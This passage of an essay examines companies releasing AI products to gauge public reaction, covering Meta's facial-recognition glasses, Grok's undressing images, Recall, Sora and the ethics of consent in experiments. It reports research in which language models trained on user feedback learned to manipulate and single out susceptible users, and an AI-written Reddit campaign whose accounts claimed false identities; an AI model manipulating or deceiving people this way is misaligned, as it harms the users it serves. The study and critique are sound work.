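Micah Carroll and colleagues analyzed this problem for AI systems in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). A standard model of an AI agent includes a set of situations, the actions available in each, and a fixed reward that represents what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues let the person's preferences change, including in response to the agent's actions, and asked which version of the person the agent should serve.

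Suppose users value a new feature at −2 a month at first and at +3 a month once they are used to it, while going without it is worth 0. The developer should not release it if their original preferences decide the matter, but should if their later ones do. A developer might try to be fair to both by adding up the monthly values. If users take three months to get used to the feature, the first year is worth 3 × (−2) + 9 × 3 = 21, which is above 0 and so favors release.

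But suppose the developer gets people to accept the feature in one month instead of three. The total rises to −2 + 11 × 3 = 31, although the feature is the same. This way of counting rewards the developer for changing people as well as for serving them. The figures also could mean either that people discovered a strange new tool was useful or that they lost the habit of expecting to be left alone.

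Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and found that each one either permitted influence people might not want or was too cautious. One of the cautious options is to act only if the person would prefer the result to doing nothing under every set of preferences they might come to have. Facebook's News Feed would have failed that test, as would most things people have to try before they like them.

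Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues later tested the incentive itself in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), training language models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users where it worked. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models could learn to single them out and behave normally with the others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment does not establish how often this happens with real people, but it shows how a product could have excellent average feedback and almost no complaints while treating a few people very badly.

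*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers align each system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected could agree on, rather than with preferences. Someone would still have to find out what those people could agree to, and a record of satisfied use would not be enough to show it. The proposal is close to Taebi's view of nuclear waste.

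### Meta's plan to launch while its critics were busy

The silence described so far arose more or less by itself, but a company can also plan for it. On February 13, 2026, Kashmir Hill and colleagues at The New York Times published *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition Technology to Its Smart Glasses*, which drew on an internal Meta memo. The company was working on a feature called Name Tag that would identify people in front of the wearer. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), engineers had considered one version that recognized only people connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, and another that recognized anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram.

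In a March letter to Zuckerberg, three senators quoted the memo's recommendation to launch "during a dynamic political environment", when "civil society groups that we would expect to attack us" would be occupied elsewhere (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* adds that Meta intended to release the feature first at a conference for blind people.

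Companies choose launch dates for many reasons, and one division's memo does not prove that Meta's leaders agreed with it. But its writers evidently expected serious objections. If Meta had followed their advice and then heard few objections, it could not honestly have treated the quiet as acceptance. It would have chosen the date partly to avoid criticism, making it more likely that people objected without being heard.

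Press coverage disrupted Meta's timing by drawing opposition before the feature's release. On the day of the Times report, EPIC (2026), an American privacy organization, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and state enforcers, asking them to block the release. More than 70 advocacy groups eventually urged Meta to abandon the feature. The senators asked how Meta would get consent from bystanders and reminded Zuckerberg that the company had shut down face recognition on Facebook in 2021, citing growing concerns about the technology.

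On June 4, WIRED reported that the software was already on people's phones. Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) summarizes the findings. Since January, Meta had been adding parts of the system to the phone app for its glasses, which had more than 50 million downloads. One AI model detected faces, another cropped them, and a third turned them into data that the app could compare with faces stored on the phone. In a version from May, Meta called the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met." Meta had not switched on the feature for consumers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, examined the app and confirmed that it contained the code and a format that described each face in 2,048 numbers.

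Ryan Daniels, a Meta spokesman, told WIRED that the code was "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features. He said nothing had shipped to consumers and Meta would be fully transparent about anything it released. The company also said it was not building a central database of faces. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said Meta could not answer questions about how the system would work because "the feature does not exist."

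Meta had removed the code by the following Monday. Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reports that this was one day after WIRED's discovery and that Meta denied the timing was related. Quintin and Alajaji (2026), writing for EFF in *VICTORY*, credited public outcry. Meta offered no explanation that would make the one-day gap look like a coincidence, so EFF is probably right. Either way, as with Grammarly's Expert Review, nobody had complained about the code for months only because nobody had found it.

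*Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said in July that the company was still considering face identification. He said that blind people's most common request is to know who is in the room, meaning people they already know. Veterans with brain injuries had asked for similar help. The senators' letter also acknowledged the benefit to blind users. These needs are strong reasons to build some version of the feature, and they make the planned conference launch look more defensible, since it would have started with people who had a real need. But Meta's earliest feedback would then have come from the people most likely to welcome the feature.

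Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg again in October about the camera glasses, calling them a product "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). No matter when Meta launches face recognition, it is unlikely to hear from many of those bystanders, because a stranger on a train will usually not know that their name has appeared in the wearer's display.

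## Why companies retract, and what retraction cannot undo

Even if the stranger on the train found out and complained, nothing would change unless Meta acted on the complaint. The argument for releasing a product to find out what people will accept assumes that the developer will act on what it sees and can reverse its mistakes. Companies do sometimes act. Meta dropped Muse Image tagging within three days. But a company that gives in to pressure may have learned only how much pressure it can tolerate.

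### What makes a company give way

The best evidence comes from boycotts, which resemble a backlash but usually include a stated demand, so researchers can tell whether the company conceded. King studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005 in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 conceded, according to a business-school summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. That 37% rate is probably too high for boycotts in general, because newspapers ignore many of them. When King and two colleagues later followed 300 large companies chosen at random, they found 210 boycotts, and the company gave in to about 22% of them, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015).

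Companies in the 2008 study were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined. A recent fall in sales made no statistically significant difference. King says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that media attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying.

This evidence is observational, and journalists may write more about companies that have behaved worse. If so, media attention partly reflects how good the boycotters' case is, and companies that respond to that attention are less cynical than they seem.

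Executives do have reason to fear bad publicity more than lost customers. Danye Wang and two colleagues tracked store visits and card payments at more than 500 companies from 2018 to 2020. After bad news about a company's environmental or social conduct, its stores often lost less than one visit a day, and visits almost always returned to normal within six weeks, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026). Wang suggests that companies may do best to wait for a protest to pass, though Target's sales have not recovered from one. Investors seem to react more than shoppers. King and Sarah Soule studied 28 years of protests against companies and found that share prices fell by 0.4% to 1% on average, but that bigger protests did not cause bigger falls, according to BYU, where King then taught.

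Some groups are also much better than others at attracting reporters. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) found that boycotts got more coverage when they involved a formal organization, a public demonstration or a celebrity's endorsement. A union and a well-known actor backed the campaign against Muse Image tagging.

The political economist David Baron modeled contests like these in *Private Politics* (2003), which covers conflicts that activists and companies settle without lawmakers or courts, including the bargaining that ends a boycott. The outcome of such bargaining is weak evidence of public opinion, because the share of people who object matters to the company only if it affects how much the company expects to lose. Suppose a feature is worth $2 million to a company. If 70% of people dislike it but nobody organizes them, the company might expect the complaints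 to cost it $1 million, and it will keep the feature. If only 10% dislike it but they include a union and several reporters, the company might expect a cost of $5 million and withdraw it.

Baron's later *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* adds that activists prefer "softer" targets, companies that a campaign can hurt more easily, and that some companies are too hard to hurt to be worth targeting. This result comes from a mathematical model, not observation, but it suggests that if two companies released the same feature to the same public, only one might retract it.

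Employees can also force a reversal. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons. Employees are expensive to replace and know what the company is doing before the public does, so a few thousand of them can have more influence than a much larger number of users.

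Regulators change the bargaining between companies and activists. Egorov and Harstad (2015) modeled a company, a group of activists and a regulator that can impose rules. Without the regulator, the company's ability to change its own conduct helps the activists and hurts the company. With the regulator, that ability helps the company and hurts the activists, presumably because the company can offer a modest change in the hope of avoiding a stricter rule. An early, partial concession may therefore be an attempt to negotiate with the government.

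When a company withdraws a feature, outsiders can infer that it expected keeping the feature to do the company more harm than good, but not how many people disliked it. The company may not know that either.

### Grok's image editing, January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Elon Musk controls both companies, and X let anyone prompt Grok in a public post. Someone could attach a woman's picture, type "remove her clothes" and get an edited version that others could see.

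AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, examined over 20,000 images made by Grok. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that more than half showed people in "minimal attire", most of them women, and about 2% appeared to show minors. Genevieve Oh, a researcher, monitored the Grok account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, compared with an average of 79 an hour for the five other leading sites for such images.

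According to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, many of the people in the pictures reported them to X and got no answer. X therefore had exact descriptions of the harm from the people it was harming before it made any concession, but it changed the feature only after governments became involved.

| January 2026 | Pressure | X's concession |
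|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, demands an explanation by January 9 | None |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to preserve its documents about Grok | None |
| 9 | Ofcom's deadline arrives | Only paying subscribers can make images |
| 9 | The British government calls the new limit "insulting" to victims | None |
| 10–11 | Indonesia blocks Grok, then Malaysia does | None |
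| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | None |
| 14 | California opens an investigation | Later that day, X announces wider restrictions for all users |

Limiting the tool to subscribers was a strange remedy. In theory, X could identify abusers more easily with their credit cards on file, but Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, pointed out that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, told Nolan that many of the accounts making sexual pictures of her were already verified, and she called the change "a money grab". The prime minister's spokesperson complained that it turned a tool for making unlawful images "into a premium service".

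Over the next five days, the pressure became riskier to ignore. Two countries blocked Grok, and Ofcom (2026) began an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or, in the most serious cases, a court order blocking X in Britain. American senators had also urged Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores. Because these threats came together, nobody outside the company can tell which one persuaded it. X may also have needed some of that time to build a filter, although it could have switched off image editing entirely in the meantime, as Google did with Google Earth.

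The details of X's January 14 announcement, more than its timing, suggest that the company was worried about legal liability. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users. But it blocked users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". If X had concluded that people do not want strangers to make such pictures of them, it should have blocked them in every country.

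Laws are one way a society tells companies what it will accept, and X could have read them before the release. Sharing intimate images of people without their consent was already a crime in Britain.

After the restrictions, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the ones WIRED had identified. In July, Jess Asato, a British MP, asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop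 Grok* (2026).

Regulators started fast but then slowed down. The threat of an Ofcom investigation seems to have produced more change in nine days than the investigation did in the next nine months. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction in this case, so it could investigate only X, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that the case was still open on October 14, with no decision on whether X had broken the law. By then, Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content.

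### What remains after a feature is gone

A company can switch off a feature on its own servers in an afternoon, as defenders of early release say, but that only prevents further use. If Grok kept making images at the rate Oh measured, it produced about 640,000 between Monday, January 5, when Ofcom first contacted X, and Friday, when the feature was limited to subscribers. The true figure could be quite different, because Oh measured a single day and the rate surely varied. Still, a four-day delay, which would be quick for most corporate decisions, probably left hundreds of thousands of images in existence.

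X can delete those images from its own site but not from the phones of people who saved them. A woman whose colleagues have seen a fake picture of her can't make them forget it. A court might order X to compensate her, but money would not return her to the position she was in before the release. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images that Grok generated on X at 23,000 or more.

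Personal data can also outlast the feature that collected it. If a company trains a model on people's photographs, deleting the photographs does not remove what the model learned from them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission therefore required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete both its users' pictures and the face-recognition models it had developed with them. Companies that announce a retraction rarely offer to delete their models too.

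Reversal is hardest when a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. The developer can take down its own copy, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep using and sharing them. In August 2024 the startup Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, almost two years after publishing it there. Other people had copies and uploaded them again. The argument for learning by releasing does not apply to models like this, because the developer can't withdraw the product after seeing the reaction.

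A release can also change what people expect from one another, and OpenAI's Sora is a recent example. In March 2026, less than six months after launching the video app, OpenAI announced that it would close it. A spokesperson said that demand for computing power was growing and that the Sora team would focus on simulating the physical world to help develop robots. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that the app had used a lot of computing power without earning enough to justify it, and that people in the industry thought it had fallen behind its rivals. OpenAI also wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney.

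The earlier anger over copyright had led OpenAI to change Sora's rules, but the company closed the app for business reasons. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI, told Field that this made him angry. He was not sorry to see the app go, but he argued that in six months OpenAI had normalized a world in which people can't tell whether a video in their feed is real, whether it is a joke or footage of a war. "The consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone," he said.

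Gregory gave no measurements, and it would be hard to separate Sora's effect from that of other video generators, some of which were apparently better. People had also been worrying about deepfakes for years. But his argument holds as long as Sora caused some of the doubt and closing the app did not restore people's trust, and both seem likely. Someone who has been fooled by a few convincing videos has good reason to doubt the next one, whoever made it.

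Competitors make a launch harder to undo. When a company launches a popular product, they learn that people want it, and they can keep selling their own versions after the original is withdrawn. OpenAI could reverse its decision to close Sora, but it had no power to stop other companies from selling similar products. By the time Sora closed, someone who wanted to make a realistic fake video could use another company's model.

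Removing a product can harm people who have come to depend on it, as it did some users attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI withdrew Sora from software developers, any who had built a product on it had to find a replacement or shut down. As Collingridge warned, this harm grows the longer a company waits to see how people react.

### Did the lesson of Recall last?

Microsoft's Recall is a good test of whether a retraction lasts, because the feature came back. After the criticism of May and June 2024, Microsoft spent months redesigning it. In the version the critics had examined, other programs running under the user's account could read the text Recall had extracted from the screen. In September, Microsoft described a new version that processed the snapshots in an isolated part of the computer's memory. This version kept the opt-in and the identity check Microsoft had promised in June, and it let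 users remove Recall from Windows. Volunteers began testing it in November, and Microsoft released it to owners of the new PCs on April 25, 2025, 340 days after first announcing Recall.

On a favorable reading, Microsoft listened and fixed the design. Its critics had identified specific weaknesses, and it addressed most of them at considerable expense. Making Recall opt-in also let Microsoft count the people who want it enough to turn it on, which it couldn't learn from a backlash.

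A less favorable reading is that Microsoft never reconsidered whether computers should keep a searchable record of everything on the screen, and waited until fewer people were paying attention. King gave companies roughly this advice in 2017, saying that those facing a boycott might do better to "wait it out" because the news moves on so quickly.

Microsoft's redesign of Recall is hard to explain if the company was only waiting for the backlash to fade. By Wang's figures, shoppers forget bad news within six weeks, so Microsoft could have released the June version that autumn with much less work. But the redesign mainly protected the people who own the computers. If someone sends a private message to a friend who uses Recall, the friend's computer may save a picture of the message, and the sender can't turn this off. This problem remained after Recall's release, so in May 2025 the private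 messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows version by default.

A better test of whether a company has learned is what it does with its next product, before anyone has complained. Microsoft's record is mixed. When it introduced experimental AI agents for Windows in late 2025, it left them off by default. But in September 2024, three months after Microsoft retreated on Recall, its subsidiary LinkedIn was already using members' data to train AI unless they opted out. LinkedIn suspended this in Britain after the country's data-protection regulator raised concerns, then resumed it in November 2025, still with an opt-out default. LinkedIn runs largely as a separate business, which may explain the difference. The difference also suggests that the Windows team learned a lesson that Microsoft did not apply across the company.

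A lasting lesson would be a written rule that applies to later products and that someone is responsible for enforcing. For Recall, the rule might be that no Microsoft product records or reuses people's personal material until they agree. For Grok, it might be that nobody releases a tool for editing photographs of real people until testers have tried and failed to use it to undress someone in a photograph.

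Companies do sometimes adopt rules like this under pressure. In a study of 300 large companies, King and his colleagues found that the companies that activists targeted most often were the most likely to set up a committee on social responsibility or publish regular reports on it. Some of these companies may have wanted only to deflect criticism, but the committees and reports usually became permanent and brought in employees who cared about the issue. For years Nike denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories, then adopted a code of conduct for the factories in 1999 and began auditing them.

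People can easily mistake public relations for this kind of change. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) examined 221 boycotts and found that companies responded by publicizing more of their good works, particularly when the boycott was widely covered. These announcements can dilute the criticism without the company conceding anything. OpenAI published a post about strengthening Sora's safeguards one day before news of the app's closure.

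Even a written rule may last only as long as the company finds it convenient. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, then removed the pledge in February 2025. By then, many of the employees who had protested had left, and rival AI companies were working with the military.

A law is harder for a company to drop. In September 2026, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. A European Union ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December. These rules cover companies that had no part in the Grok affair, which a retraction by X could not. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help if regulators do not enforce existing ones. European law already required X to assess the risks of its service, but X had filed three annual reports without mentioning Grok. The European Commission's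 case against X was still pending when the ban took effect.

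## Whether release is an experiment that needs consent

Laws against deepfakes limit what a company may release. They do not address Hamza Chaudhry's more general complaint, that OpenAI was experimenting on the public. A university psychologist who wanted to see how people react to finding their faces in strangers' pictures would normally have to ask them first, and Meta asked nobody. Stated as an argument, the complaint has three premises and a conclusion:

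1. A company that releases a feature to learn how people react is experimenting on them.
2. Experiments on people need their informed consent.
3. Terms of service do not supply that consent, and bystanders have not even seen the terms.
4. So it is wrong to release a feature to learn how people react.

A defender of early release has to reject at least one premise. It is hard to argue that accepting terms of service counts as consent, but the claim that experiments always need consent is weaker than it looks.

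### Society as a laboratory

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983) that engineering is social experimentation, because engineers cannot know everything a product will do until people use it. They concluded that engineers need the informed consent of the people affected. Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer made a similar case in "Society as a Laboratory" (1994), writing of "real-world experiments" whose risks nobody can fully predict. In 2007 a group of experts advising the European Commission worried that citizens were becoming subjects in "experiments which are not called by name".

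*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) counts a technology as experimental only if people have little practical experience with it. By that standard, the introduction of Google Glass, an early pair of camera glasses, was an experiment, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A broader definition that included every product with unpredictable effects would cover almost everything sold.

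Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, doubts that introducing a technology into society counts as an experiment. In a scientific experiment, the researcher sets the conditions from outside the system and then leaves it alone to see what happens. Nobody stands outside a society in that way. Users, regulators and competitors all change a new technology's surroundings for their own reasons, and a company that redesigns its product in response to complaints changes what it meant to test. It is then unclear what anyone has learned, or about what. Kroes concludes that ethicists should be cautious about applying rules developed for science, such as informed consent, to the introduction of technology.

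He is right that the evidence is weak. OpenAI changed Sora's copyright rule after three days, so it never learned how people would have felt about the original rule after a month. Poor controls make a release a worse experiment, but they don't make it safer for the people in it. Researchers ask volunteers for consent in a drug trial mainly because the drug might hurt them, and it could hurt them just as easily without a control group.

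A better objection to the first premise is that a company can learn from a release without having released the feature in order to learn. A bakery learns something when a new loaf fails to sell, but it baked the loaf to make money, and few people would say it had experimented on its customers. One test is whether the company would have released the same feature, in the same form, if it could learn nothing from the reaction. Meta probably would have released tagging anyway, because it wanted people to use its image generator.

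OpenAI is in a more awkward position because its leaders have said that they release products partly to learn. Mims (2023), in *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies’ Guinea Pigs*, quotes Sam Altman's view that it was critical to show people the company's tools early, "while still somewhat broken", to get enough input. The more a company defends early release as a way to learn, the harder it is to deny that it is running an experiment. If it says instead that it was simply launching a product, it can't use what it learned to justify the harm.

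In practice, companies have both motives, and modern software makes them hard to separate. Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology) that software firms have replaced finished releases with a "continual beta", in which they watch people use a changing product in real time. She also argues that some business models now depend on having a population to test on. So the first premise is true of some releases and partly true of many others.

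### What the research rules cover

The Common Rule is the main American regulation on research with human subjects. It applies to research conducted or funded by the many federal agencies that have adopted it, and it defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Unless a study is exempt, a committee called an institutional review board has to weigh the risks to participants and approve the study, and the researchers normally have to get informed consent.

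Most company testing falls outside the rule on both counts, because the company usually spends its own money and wants to improve its product, not contribute to science. Drugs and medical devices are an exception, because the Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for their trials. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* reports that social media platforms run A/B tests without asking for consent, that users rarely know about the tests, and that the risk is usually minimal.

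This gap doesn't give early release much moral support, because the rule's reach depends largely on where the federal government spends money. A psychologist with a federal grant and a company with advertising revenue could do the same thing to the same people, and only the psychologist would need permission.

The rule does show, however, that even research ethics does not treat consent as absolute. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list four conditions under which an American review board may waive it:

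- The research poses no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- Where appropriate, they give the subjects more information afterwards.

Many A/B tests would probably meet all four conditions, and a test of two shades of blue on a button certainly would. Muse Image tagging would almost certainly not have met them all, because Meta could have tried it with people who had agreed to let others use their photos.

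Sen and colleagues compare release to medical challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Ethical guidelines require the researchers to keep the infection from spreading to anyone else and to tell volunteers about the risk to others. Volunteers can't consent on behalf of their families. By the same reasoning, an Instagram user can agree to try an image generator but can't agree on behalf of a friend in the background of a photo.

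### Three experiments that people disputed

The best-known case is Facebook's emotional contagion study, recounted in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014). From January 11 to 18, 2012, the company randomly hid some posts containing positive or negative words from the News Feeds of 689,003 users. Researchers from Facebook and Cornell then checked whether the users' own posts became more or less cheerful, and found that they did, very slightly. The researchers pointed out that Facebook had added nothing to anyone's feed, that users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' pages, and that an algorithm always chose what appeared in the feed. By Facebook's figures, it picked about 300 items out of 1,500.

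When the paper came out in June 2014, many people were furious, and its lead author apologized for the distress. The journal published an expression of concern about the lack of consent but accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. Cornell's review board had decided that the study fell outside its program because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

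The Koko case involved more vulnerable people, because Koko is a service where people in distress exchange supportive messages. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter that it had used GPT-3 to help support about 4,000 people. He said they rated the AI-assisted messages above those written by humans alone, but the support stopped working once they learned about the AI, because "simulated empathy feels weird" (Advertising Law Updates' *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use*). Morris believed the law did not require informed consent. After the outcry he wrote that everyone had known about the feature during the few days it was live, which is hard to reconcile with his first account.

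Researchers at the University of Zurich went furthest in deceiving people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. In *How Far Did They Go*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later let the moderators release. For each reply, the system produced 16 candidates and another model chose one. Some replies were based on a model's guesses about the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, made from that person's earlier posts. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own. Sen and colleagues mention accounts that posed as rape survivors and therapists.

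The researchers told the moderators only after they had finished. The university later said that its ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and recommended changes, but that the committee's advice was not binding.

| Experiment | Scale | What people did not know | Result | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (2012, published 2014) | 689,003 users | Facebook was hiding emotional posts | Tiny change in users' own posts | Apology, journal's expression of concern |
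| Koko (2023) | About 4,000 people | Disputed; apparently that AI had helped write the messages | Higher ratings until people knew | Koko dropped the feature |
| Zurich (2024–25) | 1,532 comments | The commenters were AI | Forum members credited each account with changing 6 to 12 minds | Accounts banned, lead researcher warned, draft paper withdrawn |

Facebook's critics and defenders argued over whether users had consented to the experiment by accepting the terms of service. The journalist Kashmir Hill found that Facebook had added "research" to its data policy only in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Even an earlier clause would have fallen well short of what the legal scholar James Grimmelmann considers the minimum. Puschmann and Bozdag quote his list, which includes a description of the research, its foreseeable risks, someone to contact with questions, and a way to opt out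 without a penalty. They also quote Mary DeRosa's remark that some users would knowingly have consented to such research, but that probably none did.

The third premise therefore seems to hold for most users, and it is hardly disputable for bystanders. A defender of the study could answer that asking for consent first would have ruined it, because people may behave differently when they know someone is manipulating their mood. Jeffrey Hancock, one of the study's authors, suggested telling users afterwards instead. Grimmelmann replied that if a risk of skewed results could outweigh the need for consent, researchers would never need it.

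A developer that wants to know what people will accept can't use that excuse, even if it works for a study of emotions. Koko's messages got high ratings only while people apparently did not know where they came from. Someone who enjoys a message without knowing that AI wrote it has not accepted AI-written sympathy. A developer has to tell people about a feature to find out whether they accept it, so at least the informing part of informed consent improves the result.

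### Is a test worse than an untested policy?

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist at the American health system Geisinger, has the best reply to the consent argument. She points out that people who object to experiments often don't object when someone in charge imposes an untested policy on everyone. Her example is Pearson, an education company that randomly varied whether its software showed students encouraging messages. People criticized Pearson for experimenting on students, although they had not complained about the earlier software without messages and would probably have accepted messages for everyone. The students who saw no messages attempted more problems.

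Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested this reaction in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. One group read that the director had the precautions printed on doctors' badges, and another that the director put up posters. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the average rating was 3.9 for the badges, 4.4 for the posters and 2.7 for the experiment.

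Ratings followed the same pattern in most of the other situations. For the design of self-driving cars, 12% and 19% of people objected to the two policies, and 28% objected to a test comparing them.

None of the descriptions mentioned consent. Yet in four studies where the researchers classified people's comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made this complaint, although the policy also gave patients no choice. Meyer and colleagues argue that adopting an ordinary policy is often like running one arm of an experiment without the other.

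The consent argument has a flaw. If two companies switch on the same feature for everyone, it condemns only the one that is trying to learn from the reaction, even though that company will remove the feature if people are upset and the other does not care how they react.

In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) doubted that people dislike experiments as such. For example, if 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, then 30% will object to a dairy dessert and 30% to a peanut dessert, but 60% will object to an experiment that assigns people one or the other at random. They reanalyzed seven of Meyer's nine scenarios and estimated that people rated the experiment about the same as whichever policy they liked less (3.48 against 3.44).

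Meyer's team responded by asking the same people to judge all the options. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, found that 24% of 1,955 people objected to an experiment without objecting to either policy in it. The dessert example can't explain these people's objections. But 37% ranked the experiment as the best option, so opinion was more divided than hostile. A later team reproduced the original effect but did not find it consistently in six altered versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that those versions changed too many things at once to show why the effect was inconsistent.

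People also seem less opposed to experiments when they have to make a real decision. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about a program to replace old refrigerators in poor households. Only 39% picked an experiment as the morally best way to run it. When the choice could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72% of another group chose the experiment, as did 67% of a small sample of policy experts. They were choosing for other people, though, and some stood to earn money by predicting the results. The study shows that people value the knowledge an experiment brings, but provides little evidence of how they feel when they are its subjects.

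Consent would not satisfy everyone either. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, a survey of clinicians' and the public's views on medical trials, Vogt, Heck and colleagues mention separate work in which many people objected even when the researchers promised to get consent.

Meyer's argument helps a developer only when the policies being compared are both acceptable, and she grants that people can reasonably insist on consenting before anyone imposes an untested policy on them. Many people found the opt-out default in Muse Image tagging objectionable in itself. Dietvorst and colleagues make the same point about Facebook and the dating site OkCupid, which had told some couples they were a good match when its algorithm rated them a bad one. That lie would have been just as wrong if OkCupid had told it to everyone and measured nothing.

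Meyer's reasoning also counts against releasing a feature to everybody and watching what happens, because that is the untested policy. If imposing a feature on all users needs at least as much justification as testing it on half of them, a company can't avoid the demand for consent by calling the release a launch instead of an experiment. The justification needed depends on how the release affects people, whether or not anyone records the results.

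### When one person can say no for everyone

Van de Poel, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, objects that when nobody can be left out, requiring each person's consent would give every individual a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. Suppose a change would affect a town of 10,000 people, and each of them independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so the rule would almost always block projects such as a new power station or a change to the bus routes.

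The veto problem is more serious for risks that people can't refuse individually. A person can refuse a sunscreen containing nanoparticles without stopping anyone else from using it, but can't refuse the risk of a meltdown at the local nuclear plant. Tagging is more like the sunscreen, because Meta could leave out the photos of any Instagram user who said no and let others go ahead. The veto problem is therefore a poor defense of Meta's opt-out default, but a much better defense of releasing a chatbot or a video generator, whose effects on schools or on trust in the news reach people who never use it.

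Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had these wider effects in mind when she compared OpenAI's approach to putting a possible carcinogen in the drinking water to see whether it causes cancer. "After, you can't take it back," she told Mims. Her research suggests that people form lasting opinions soon after they first encounter a new idea, so a chatbot that confidently misinforms them at that point could do damage that a later correction would not repair.

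The comparison exaggerates the typical danger, since most wrong answers from a chatbot do far less harm than cancer. It is more accurate about choice, because someone who drinks from the public water supply can't easily opt out.

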